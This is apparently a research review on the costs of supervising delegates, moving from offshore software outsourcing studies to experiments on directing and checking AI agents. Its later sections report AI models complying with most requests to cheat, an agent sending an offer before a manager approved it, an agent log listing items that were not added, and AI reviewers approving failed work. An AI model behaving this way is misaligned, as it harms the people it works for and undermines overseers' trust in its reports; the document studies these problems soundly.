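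The lower price of offshore work explains much of why managing it takes five to ten times as large a share of the contract price as managing domestic work. Rottman and Lacity give typical rates of about $25 an hour offshore and $65 to $125 at home. If the contracts behind their percentages were priced at roughly those rates, offshore clients spent about $12.50 on transaction costs for each hour of work they bought, and domestic clients spent between $3.25 and $12.50. Offshore clients therefore spent between one and four times as much per hour as domestic clients. Including transaction costs, an offshore hour cost about $37.50, well below the cheapest domestic hour, though the hours may not have been equally productive.

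### Why offshore clients watched so closely

Rottman and Lacity describe the extra work of managing offshore vendors as micromanagement. American clients asked domestic vendors for a status report every week or two, but many wanted one from offshore vendors every day. They read the résumés of a domestic vendor's staff, while many interviewed every member of an offshore team. They trusted domestic staff to ask when something was unclear, but spent extra time questioning offshore staff to check their understanding.

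Writing the requirements was also expensive. The Indian vendors in the study followed the Capability Maturity Model, a demanding quality standard that calls for extensive documentation, while most of their clients were used to settling details in conversation. One project manager complained that moving a button required a 20-page analysis, and a team member at a biotechnology company said that documenting some projects cost more than the results were worth.

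Even long documents left out what their writers took for granted. Some clients were surprised that the vendor's staff didn't know what a mortgage was. Another vendor, following the rule in India, built software that let a woman change her name only if she had recently married. One supplier's chief executive responded by deliberately sending clients a specialist in the quality standard who knew nothing about their business. Anything in the requirements that confused the specialist would probably confuse the programmers too.

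These problems could arise even with an honest and hard-working vendor. But a client who reads daily reports may be checking for laziness, misunderstanding or both, and management spending given as a percentage of contract value doesn't separate the two.

### Six projects at one German bank

Dibbern and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing six software projects that a large German financial company had sent to Indian vendors. Three projects developed software and three maintained existing systems. The researchers conducted 27 interviews, most lasting about two hours, with the bank's managers and team members and with the vendors' staff. They sorted the client's extra costs into four categories:

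- Specification and design means defining what the software must do and, where necessary, how its parts should fit together.
- Knowledge transfer means teaching the vendor about the client's business and existing systems.
- Coordination means dividing up the work and linking the people on both sides.
- Control means making sure that the vendor's work meets the client's objectives, either by watching it or by testing the result.

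The first two categories belong to specification cost. Coordination is mostly monitoring, and control includes both monitoring and checking. Correction has no category of its own, so when the bank's programmers stepped in to help the vendor, their time was counted under one of the other categories.

The bank did not record the hours its managers spent on the vendors. One manager described working 14 to 16 hours a day, time that was not included in any calculation. The researchers therefore used the interviews to rate each cost as low, medium or high, and the bank's project managers later agreed with the overall ratings.

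| Project | Client-specific knowledge needed | Specification, design and knowledge transfer | Coordination and control | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High | Low to medium | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | Medium | High | High |
| Maintaining a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
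| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintaining software for corporate customers' access | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Building a web portal | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Costs were highest where the vendor needed the most knowledge that only the client had. The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that even the bank's staff had forgotten. The bank had expected to do 40% of the work, but one manager estimated that it ended up doing 70%. The web portal required little of this knowledge, because a competent developer could build it without understanding how the bank calculated the rates shown on it.

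The two most expensive projects show that a knowledge gap can add to a client's costs in different ways. On the current-account system, the bank put its effort into explaining, specifying and designing. On the billing system, it spent less on explanation and took back control of everything except the programming.

#### How much was opportunism

Dibbern and colleagues found little sign of the opportunism that transaction-cost economists warn about. The bank's staff described the vendors' workers as highly motivated, even on the two hardest projects. The bank still spent more time than planned looking for errors, because those workers had misunderstood what it needed.

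Staffing was the exception. Many of the vendors' employees had come straight from university, and some vendors moved experienced people to other clients once the work was under way. One vendor said its experts started a project and then handed it to a local team. The researchers consider this opportunism if the vendor did not mention it before signing. The manager of the payment platform responded by reviewing the CVs of almost everyone the vendor proposed.

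#### Experience, turnover and distance

Prior experience helped most when it was with the same client and similar systems. The customer-access project cost the bank little extra even though it needed more inside knowledge than the web portal. Its project leader had already worked for the bank, and a colleague knew how the bank's systems connected. The vendor rebuilding the current-account system had also worked for the bank, but on very different projects, and costs were still high.

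The customer-access project was also the only one of the six in which the client paid for time and materials, and the only one without complaints about quality. With one such case, it's impossible to tell how much of the low cost came from experienced people and how much from the contract.

When a trained person left, the bank had to explain everything again to a replacement. On the billing system, one key person learned a great deal and then quit. The bank's staff also spent time arranging passwords and system access for each new coordinator who came to Germany. The current-account project was one of the two most expensive even though its vendor lost only 7% to 8% of its people, compared with an Indian average of about 30%.

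Physical distance raised costs because some things were much easier to explain in person, with a sheet of paper on the table. Bringing the vendor's staff to Germany solved that problem but created more work for the bank. The manager of the billing system estimated that coordinating them took three extra employees and could easily add €600,000 to the cost.

The German interviewees also said that Indian colleagues seldom admitted when they had not understood something and tended to follow a specification without questioning it. The bank began asking the vendor's staff to explain each point back, which revealed misunderstandings early but took more time. A member of one vendor's team saw no cultural problem. The researchers, who were German or had trained in Germany, acknowledge that their background may have affected the analysis.

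Time zones caused no extra cost in these projects, but *Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (Looi and Szepan, 2026), which surveyed 80 customers, found that vendors within five hours of the customer's time zone needed less project management and caused fewer communication problems than vendors farther away. The results are compatible because India is only three and a half to four and a half hours ahead of Germany, depending on the season. The survey would count it as near for a German client but far for one in New York or San Francisco. The survey may have been done several years before it was published, since the research it builds on ends in 2019.

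Dibbern and colleagues' ratings are good evidence about which costs arose and why, but weaker evidence about their size. The researchers deliberately chose some projects with high extra costs and some with low ones, so the table can't show how common expensive projects are. They also rated the costs and their likely causes from the same interviews. A manager who found a project exhausting may have described it as both costly and unusually complicated, which would make the link between cost and complexity look stronger than it was.

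### How the cost falls as both sides learn

Some of the burden in these studies came from the relationship being new. In the early 1990s, the oil company BP Exploration needed two months to agree on performance targets with its IT vendors. A year later it took a week, and the year after that an afternoon, according to Barthélemy. By then BP had learned how to set targets and the vendors knew what it expected.

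Rottman and Lacity attribute much of the micromanagement to this learning curve. Most clients started with small pilot projects to save money and relied on offshore vendors for quality or strategy only later. An equipment manufacturer spent three years in the pilot stage because of false starts and changes of supplier. A biotechnology company ran 17 pilots with four Indian suppliers and was ready to move past the pilot stage within 18 months. In several pilots, it gave parts of the same project to two suppliers to compare them directly.

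A later case suggests that the learning period can outlast many projects. *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* (2015) compares a Dutch software company's own team with its Indian vendor's team. Based on wages alone, the saving might seem to be as high as 90%. But when the researchers included costs such as knowledge transfer, travel, staff turnover and miscommunication, they found that the offshore team took three years to reach an hourly cost comparable with the Dutch team's, and five years to get close to breaking even. The main cost to control was training replacements for people who had left. The researchers had evidence for the direct costs but relied on people's perceptions for the indirect ones, so the exact timing is uncertain.

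Experience also makes the cost easier to predict. Larsen et al. (2012) found that complexity leads firms to misjudge the cost of offshoring, and that these errors are smaller in firms with more experience and a stronger focus on organisational design. A first-time client is therefore likely to face high management costs and to budget too little for them.

### What the contract changes

Under a fixed-price contract, the client must specify most of the work before signing, because the vendor can't quote a price for undefined work. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked and can settle many details along the way, which saves effort before signing but requires more coordination afterwards. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink, 2016) examines this trade-off.

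As an invented example, suppose a client spends 20 hours writing a full specification for a fixed-price contract, and four hours specifying and renegotiating each later change. Under time and materials, the client spends six hours at the start and two hours a week for ten weeks, which is enough to deal with changes as they come up. The fixed-price contract takes 20 hours to supervise with no changes, 24 with one and 28 with two, compared with 26 for time and materials. The more uncertain the client is about the requirements, the stronger the case for time and materials.

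Benaroch and colleagues tested related predictions on 210 software contracts that a large European bank signed between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 128 had a fixed price, 52 paid for time and materials, and 30 combined the two. The researchers counted three kinds of clauses. Safeguards, such as warranties and penalties, protect the client. Coordination clauses set milestones, meetings and intermediate deliveries, and adaptability clauses set out how to handle changes.

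Contracts for more complex software had more safeguards and coordination clauses. Contracts with uncertain requirements had more clauses on coordination and change, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for time-and-materials payment. This fits the idea that paying for time can replace some detailed planning. The bank also put fewer coordination and change clauses in contracts with vendors it already knew.

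Contracts that required more knowledge of the client did not have more clauses, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This can be consistent with the German study, because a client can spend weeks explaining its business without putting any of it in the contract. The measure was also crude, since it recorded only whether a contract mentioned the business processes and related systems around the software. Counting clauses shows what the two sides agreed to do, but not how many hours it took.

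The type of contract also affects what a client needs to watch for. Rottman and Lacity report that fixed-price vendors assigned their most productive people but sometimes did sloppy work to meet unrealistic deadlines. Vendors paid by the hour did better work but had a reason to use beginners, whose training the client then paid for. Someone also has to audit hourly billing. Overby reports in *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing* that project managers checked the timesheets at DHL, a logistics company that had as many as 100 projects a year with an offshore component.

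### From an offshore team to one freelancer

These percentages are a poor guide to the cost of supervising one freelancer today. For the coffee-grinder firm's $1,500 market report, the domestic range of 5% to 10% would be $75 to $150. At $60 an hour, that pays for 75 to 150 minutes of the manager's time to write the brief, answer questions, read ten pages and check the sources. The offshore figure of 50% would pay for twelve and a half hours, far more than most managers would spend on a report of that length.

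These contracts were much larger than a typical freelance job. Those in the European bank's sample averaged about $337,000, and many of Barthélemy's were worth millions. In CIO Insight's *Finding Success Offshore*, Lacity estimated that a client needed the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time offshore workers to save 20% overall on developing applications. Few clients could afford to hire a freelancer if each one required the same management structure. A client with a single freelancer has no teams to coordinate and usually no formal quality process that requires documents. There is also no vendor to replace the freelancer with a beginner, but if the freelancer leaves, the client loses all the knowledge that person acquired.

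Since the early 2000s, video calls and shared documents have probably made distance less of an obstacle. Freelance platforms such as Upwork show clients ratings from earlier customers, handle payment and can record working time, which should reduce the cost of searching and auditing. But the grinder firm would still have to explain to a highly rated freelancer why it distrusts its last distributor's sales figures.

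The causes of high costs should apply more widely than the percentages. A freelancer who has to understand how a firm works will need more explanation than one who designs a logo. The time-zone finding probably applies to freelancers too, because a question that comes in overnight can delay one person as easily as a large team.

### What the same causes would mean for an AI agent

None of these studies included an AI agent, so the predictions below are inferences from human delegates. The most important is that replacing the bank's vendors with an AI agent probably wouldn't have removed most of the extra cost. Most of that cost came from what the vendors didn't know, and an AI agent would lack the same knowledge. Only a small part came from guarding against dishonest vendors, which a delegate with no financial interest might have made unnecessary.

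An agent should be cheap to supervise on work like the web portal and expensive on work like the current-account system. How expensive depends on how much of the client-specific knowledge is written down. The manager of the bank's payment platform estimated that 60% of the relevant knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. An agent could read the written part in minutes and might work out some of the forgotten rules from the program code. Someone would still have to supply the rest.

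A modern agent already has general knowledge of industries such as mortgage lending, so a principal should spend less time explaining an industry than the American clients did. But the customer-access project benefited from people who knew that particular bank, and an agent lacks that kind of knowledge until someone gives it the client's own history.

**Turnover.** An agent that starts each session without memory is like a vendor that sends a new person every morning. Suppose a manager needs five hours to explain the business. Over ten jobs, the manager spends five hours explaining if one freelancer stays throughout, ten if the freelancer is replaced halfway, and 50 if an agent needs the full explanation every time. If the manager instead spends eight hours writing everything down and ten minutes per job updating it, the total for the agent falls to just under ten hours. These numbers are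 also invented, and the saving is possible only if someone can put the knowledge into words. A new version of the model could take back some of the time saved, because the manager has to check whether the old instructions still work.

Distance matters less with an agent, which needs no flights and works in every time zone. Unadmitted confusion could still be a problem, since an agent may guess where a careful contractor would ask. The German bank's remedy should cost less here, because a principal can tell the agent to restate the task and list its assumptions before it starts, then correct them in a few minutes. The agent could also look for gaps in a brief before anyone acts on it, as the specialist who knew nothing about the client's business did.

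New users will probably watch agents closely at first and underestimate how long this takes, as the offshore clients did. They will get better at writing briefs and spotting typical errors. Human vendors learn too, and BP's negotiations shrank to an afternoon partly because its vendors came to understand the company. How much an agent learns about a client depends on the notes it can use. Supervisory cost may therefore fall quickly in the first weeks and then level off sooner than it would with a contractor who stays for years.

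**Contract type.** Principals who pay for an agent by subscription or usage are in a similar position to clients who pay for time and materials. They can start with a rough brief and change it without renegotiating. This should shift effort from specification to monitoring and correction, so a study that times only the writing of the brief would make agents look easier to supervise than they are. Paying a vendor for each accepted result would shift some effort back to specification, because the two sides would have to define what counts as acceptable.

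## Experiments that replace a human teammate with an AI agent

Some researchers have compared human and AI delegates directly by giving people the same job with one or the other. They recorded how much people talked to each kind of delegate, how much work people delegated, which instructions each delegate refused, and how well people reviewed the results, but they did not time the supervision itself.

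### An advertising job with a human or an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recruited 2,234 Americans online in October 2024 to make advertisments for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 976 to work in pairs with each other and 1,258 to work with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes, a chat window and a shared workspace. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI.

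The participants made 11,024 ads. Participants with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than those with a human partner. On a seven-point scale, outside raters scored the text of the AI teams' ads 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower. The AI teams' ads were also more alike in wording. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, the two groups' ads performed about equally well.

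The averages in this table are approximate, worked back from the differences that Ju and Aral report.

| Average per person in 40 minutes | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ads submitted | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Messages sent | 22 | 35 |
| Share of messages about the task | 38% | 47% |
| Share of social and emotional messages | 56% | 46% |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |
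| Direct changes to the text | 1,400 | 380 |

The 50% gain is per worker, and a human pair has two workers, so a pair still made more ads in total (about 7.7) than a person with the agent (5.8). If one member of the pair were a principal and the other a contractor, each ad would take 5.2 minutes of the principal's time, compared with 6.9 with the agent, but the principal would also have to pay for 5.2 minutes of the contractor's time. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the agent is cheaper unless the principal's time costs more than about three times as much as the contractor's. For a manager whose time costs $60 an hour, a contractor would have to charge less than about $20 an hour to be cheaper. These minutes include the principal's own writing and designing, so they do not measure supervision alone.

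#### More instructions and no less small talk

People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. Ju and Aral used an AI model to sort the messages and found that the share of social and emotional messages was 19% lower with an AI partner. They also report the same difference as 23% higher in human teams.

People sent more messages to an AI partner than to a human one, but a smaller share of them were social and emotional. Multiplying the averages gives about 16 social and emotional messages to an AI and 13 to a human, so the agent doesn't seem to have spared people much small talk. Messages about the task (instructions, plans and suggestions) rose from about eight with a human to 16 with an AI. These figures are rough, and the emotional category includes feelings about the task itself. Feedback and uncategorised messages made up less than a tenth of the total in both groups,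 so people did little of their checking in the chat.

The tone of messages also differed between human pairs and pairs with an agent. One person asked the agent for a picture of a professional at a desk, and the agent supplied it. People in human pairs apologised for fetching coffee and debated whether blue or green would look better. The real difference may be larger than the experiment shows, because only 57.4% of people with a human partner correctly identified that partner as human, and some of the others may have written as they would to a machine.

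#### Delegation and editing

The AI partner wrote 58% of the text. Human partners wrote 50% on average by definition, because whatever one member of a pair doesn't write, the other does. The delegation measure therefore mostly shows how much people relied on the agent, and it doesn't measure how willing they were to delegate to a person.

People with an AI partner also made 73% fewer direct edits. That count includes every change a person typed, including new sentences as well as corrections. People type less when an agent writes most of a headline, whether or not the headline is good, so fewer edits may not mean that the agent's work needed less correction. The experiment doesn't separately estimate the cost of correction.

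People seem to have handed over more work once they had seen the agent do well. The agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points around the times when someone praised its work. Praise had no significant effect of this kind in human pairs. If the pattern holds elsewhere, principals check early work partly to find out what to delegate, and they should need less of this checking after the first few tasks.

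More social talk was associated with more ads in human pairs, and more task talk with higher ratings in AI teams. The experiment didn't assign how people talked, so these are only correlations. Ju and Aral also write that task talk made AI teams more productive, but their estimates imply a difference of only about half an ad between a person who never mentioned the task and one who wrote about nothing else.

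The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much either partner contributed. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals developed new product ideas either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it, which suggests that AI can sometimes replace a second person's contribution.

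### Whether good managers of people are good managers of agents

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six groups of three human followers and six groups of three GPT-4o agents. About half started with the human groups, and the two sessions were a day or two apart.

The groups solved puzzles, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus it had. Each member had some clues that only they could see, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to question them, ignore irrelevant clues and divide 100% of their confidence among five possible answers. Sometimes the correct answer was 50% each for two options. A leader one standard deviation above average in skill solved 53% of the problems, and one equally far below average solved 10%.

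Leaders' scores with people and with agents had a correlation of 0.67. Each leader's average over six groups depends partly on luck, which lowers the measured correlation. When the researchers corrected for this noise, it rose to 0.81. Some of the overlap comes from being quick at typing or puzzles. When the researchers removed the effect of those abilities, the corrected correlation was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.81.

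A correlation of 0.69 means that the two leadership skills share just under half of their variance. Someone one standard deviation above the mean at leading people would, on average, be about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean at leading agents. A firm could reasonably look first among its good people managers for someone to manage agents, but skill at leading people won't always predict skill at leading agents.

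Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but they did not write significantly more words. The main difference was that leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with people, while this link was weaker and less certain with agents. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and occasionally suggested a better way to solve the puzzle.

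The test covers only part of a principal's job. Leaders had to draw out what their followers knew, whereas the German bank's managers spent much of their time explaining what only the bank knew. The leaders also had no finished work to inspect, so the correlation can't show whether someone who catches a contractor's errors will also catch an agent's. Writing instructions for an agent may be a more distinct skill. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) finds large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's goals.

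The human version of the experiment cost $114 per participant and needed two researchers to oversee it, while the AI version cost $23 and ran by itself. Part of the difference came from having to gather a large group of people at the same time.

### Delegates who refuse a bad instruction

So far the principal has checked the delegate, but a delegate can also check the principal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by giving participants a chance to cheat. Each participant sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning one cent per pip reported. Reporting ten sixes therefore earns the most, whatever the die showed.

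The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a delegate who would do the reporting. They then gave the instructions to 975 human delegates, who earned more if they complied, and to AI models. In a second game, the delegate reported the instruction writer's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

Human and AI delegates nearly always followed honest instructions. But when the principal asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two games, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for humans and machines, so differences in wording did not explain it.

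Human delegates who refuse dishonest instructions give the firm a check on its staff that it didn't ask or pay for. Suppose people at a firm delegate 1,000 tasks a year, and ten of the instructions are dishonest, such as a request to leave the strongest competitor out of a market report. At the rates in the experiments, human delegates would carry out three or four of the ten, and AI models between six and ten. To catch dishonest instructions itself, the firm would have to read all 1,000, because it wouldn't know which ones were dishonest. At two minutes each, that would take about 33 hours. Human delegates rarely refused honest instructions, so their check also places little burden on honest principals.

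The AI models were more likely to refuse when an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating followed the principal's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well. But a dishonest employee is very unlikely to add such a ban to their own request, so the firm has to foresee the misconduct and insert the ban automatically. It therefore has to pay to specify a check that used to be free.

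Purcell, Köbis and colleagues tested whether outsiders could provide the missing check. They had 600 principals instruct a human or an AI in a similar die game, where cheating could take money from a charity. Delegating to an AI caused more harm than delegating to a human. They then let observers pay to flag a principal's instruction and cancel the gain.

These results are about dishonest instructions, not mistaken ones. The German bank's staff said its vendors seldom objected to a poor specification, though such objections would be useful. A freelancer who hopes for more work may also find it harder to refuse a dishonest instruction than an anonymous participant with a few cents at stake. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so the exact compliance rates are probably out of date.

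### Delegates who exceed their authority

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on a related problem, whether an agent knows what it isn't allowed to do. The researchers built 100 simulated workdays in which the technical work is easy but the agent has to deal with colleagues played by other AI models. Human professionals also did 27 of these workdays and were graded on the same checks.

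The average agent's pass rate on the technical checks was 26 percentage points higher than the professionals'. It also led by 21 points on most checks that involved other people, such as keeping them informed or leaving decisions to them. On discretion and fairness, which includes keeping confidences, it led by only one point, with a margin of error from 11 points behind to 15 ahead. The comparison favours the agents because the professionals were new to the simulated company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than normal. Most of the professionals also had an AI assistant, so the experiment did not purely compare people with AI.

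In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did everything right on one of three attempts. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot by email before the sales manager had approved it, and on one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. A principal who checks finished work at the end of the day would be too late to stop the email. To prevent this kind of error, the principal has to approve messages before the agent sends them or restrict what it can send, which shifts effort from checking to monitoring and specification.

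One good day is also weak evidence that the agent can work without such approvals. Over three attempts, the best agent completed 84% of tasks at least once but only 50% every time. In models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher level reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but forbidden actions by only 10%.

Barres and colleagues also asked five models to judge completed workdays without seeing the list of checks. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. In the advertiser task, some models described the unapproved offer and called it correct. This supports Catalini and colleagues' concern that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. It also suggests that a principal who wants to automate supervision first has to write down what the reviewer should look for.

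### Reviewing identical work from a person or an AI

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check work differently when they think AI produced it. Because the quality of work usually changes with who does it, the experiment kept the work the same and changed only its supposed author. It gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to find planted errors in up to five documents. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The experiment took place in January 2026, according to its registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

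On average, the label had no detectable effect on how accurately managers found errors or how often they asked for another review. This suggests that managers would check equally good documents from a contractor and an agent about equally well. The result does not show whether the checks would take the same time, because every manager had 20 minutes.

The result was different for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who made up 23% of those in the initial survey. When these managers thought an AI employee had written the drafts, their accuracy score was about 16% lower than when they thought an AI tool had. The score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors. These managers were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, up from 50%, although asking unnecessarily cost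 them money. They took less responsibility for the documents and assigned more to the AI. Labelling the drafts as a human's work did not have these effects.

Extra reviews don't remove the work of checking, since someone else has to do it. But this finding is much less certain than the average result. If the same 23% applied to the people in the experiment, there were only about 60 such managers for each label. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and firms that put AI on their charts may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

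Labels can also affect correction. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra effort people made to compensate for a teammate's shortfall. People made about a third less of this effort when the teammate had human-like features than when a label clearly identified it as artificial. Giving an agent a human name and face might therefore make its supervisor less willing to repair its work. The firm would spend less on correction but could get worse results.

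### How far a partner resembles a contractor

The partners in Ju and Aral's experiment were equals who had never met. Neither could reject the other's work or withhold payment, and neither had a reputation to protect. A client can tell a contractor what to do, so some of the negotiation in the human pairs would probably disappear under a contract. But the client might spend time on things the pairs didn't need, such as agreeing on what counts as finished or auditing a bill.

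The results also understate human unreliability. In 14% of the human pairs, one partner dropped out or ran out of time, and Ju and Aral excluded those sessions because they wanted to study completed collaborations. A principal whose freelancer disappears has to find and brief another one. Including the excluded sessions would probably have made the human partners look more expensive to work with.

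The tasks were too short to include most of what made outsourcing expensive. A person can write an ad for a report after reading a page of instructions, but the German bank had to explain a 25-year-old system to its vendor. The teams also didn't have time to benefit from learning. On longer jobs, a human delegate could look worse or better than in these experiments, depending on how much there is to explain and how long the person stays.

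One person working with one AI also avoids the coordination between people that raised costs in outsourcing. Researchers don't always distinguish such pairs from teams of several people. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) found that 14 of 27 papers about one person working with one AI described their results with terms such as "team performance" or "coordination".

The age of the models affects some results more than others. Ju and Aral used GPT-4o, as did Weidmann and colleagues, and it is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may no longer produce the weaker images seen in the advertising experiment, and an agent that needs less guidance should receive fewer messages per ad. How people treat an AI partner may change more slowly than the models do. People will probably still put less effort into maintaining a relationship with an agent than with a person, and give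 an agent more work once they have seen it succeed.

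## Experiments that time people directing and checking AI agents

In one 2026 experiment, people took about four minutes to check an AI agent's answer to a research question, and they recognised only about half of the wrong answers. Such experiments time parts of supervision that the comparisons of human and AI teammates did not. Most experiments compare using an agent with doing the task alone, or compare two ways of checking an agent, so they provide little evidence about how long it takes to supervise a contractor.

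### Checking an agent that browses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser for a person. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser live, take over the controls, and read a log of every step with screenshots. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question.

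The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. In another case, the log listed three items added to a food order when the basket contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

Participants found the log long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else, yet most wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. A principal who does this spends less time monitoring but more time checking, because they have to reconstruct what happened.

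People also specified some of the task while checking the work. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. One wanted it based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only. Nobody had thought to say in the brief which calculation they wanted. A contractor would have run into the same gap, though a careful one might have asked about it.

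#### Why a clear account of the steps can mislead

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished job. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could always open the full log.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
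| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The flowchart showed the process most clearly, but people using it were the worst at detecting errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the job sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake within a step, such as opening the right page but not scrolling down, and a summary of the steps leaves out that kind of detail. The checklist directed people's attention to the answer instead, and its list of assumptions showed them choices the agent had made without asking.

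Each summary came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in question difficulty. The times also include thinking aloud. The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They used the ordinary log for four answers and an improved version, which linked a checklist to the relevant lines and screenshots, for the other four.

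| | Ordinary log | Log with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts derived from the published averages show that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The checklist made people somewhat faster and noticeably more confident, but it didn't help them find more errors. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the effect on confidence only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

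The tick marks probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. A real product that built its checklist from the agent's log would have the same weakness unless something checked the log independently.

A detection rate of 54% is low enough to affect whether delegation is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a ten-hour task, delegating beat working alone only if the check found at least about 61% of errors. The two cases differ a lot, since these participants had five minutes and nothing at stake. But they could use the browser freely, and many of them redid the task themselves. For short questions like these, a thorough check can take as long as the work.

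### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known timing experiment on AI tools is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

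Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Evidently, people can misjudge whether an AI saved them time, even right after spending hours directing it.

The researchers labelled screen recordings in ten-second steps. In 84 hours of usable video, programmers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including about 15 minutes of reviewing, cleaning up and waiting. Programmers also spent time writing prompts and were idle slightly more than without AI. They spent less time writing code and searching, but the time saved was less than the time added. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their reviewing time on output they then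 threw away.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the AI's unreliability and the size of the projects. Two others were that the programmers knew their projects very well and that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. The German bank that outsourced its software had similar problems. Someone who knows the work less well than these programmers has more to gain from delegating it, whether to an AI or a contractor.

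#### Why later results differ

METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
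| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The tools had improved, and programmers increasingly used agents that work through a task alone. METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

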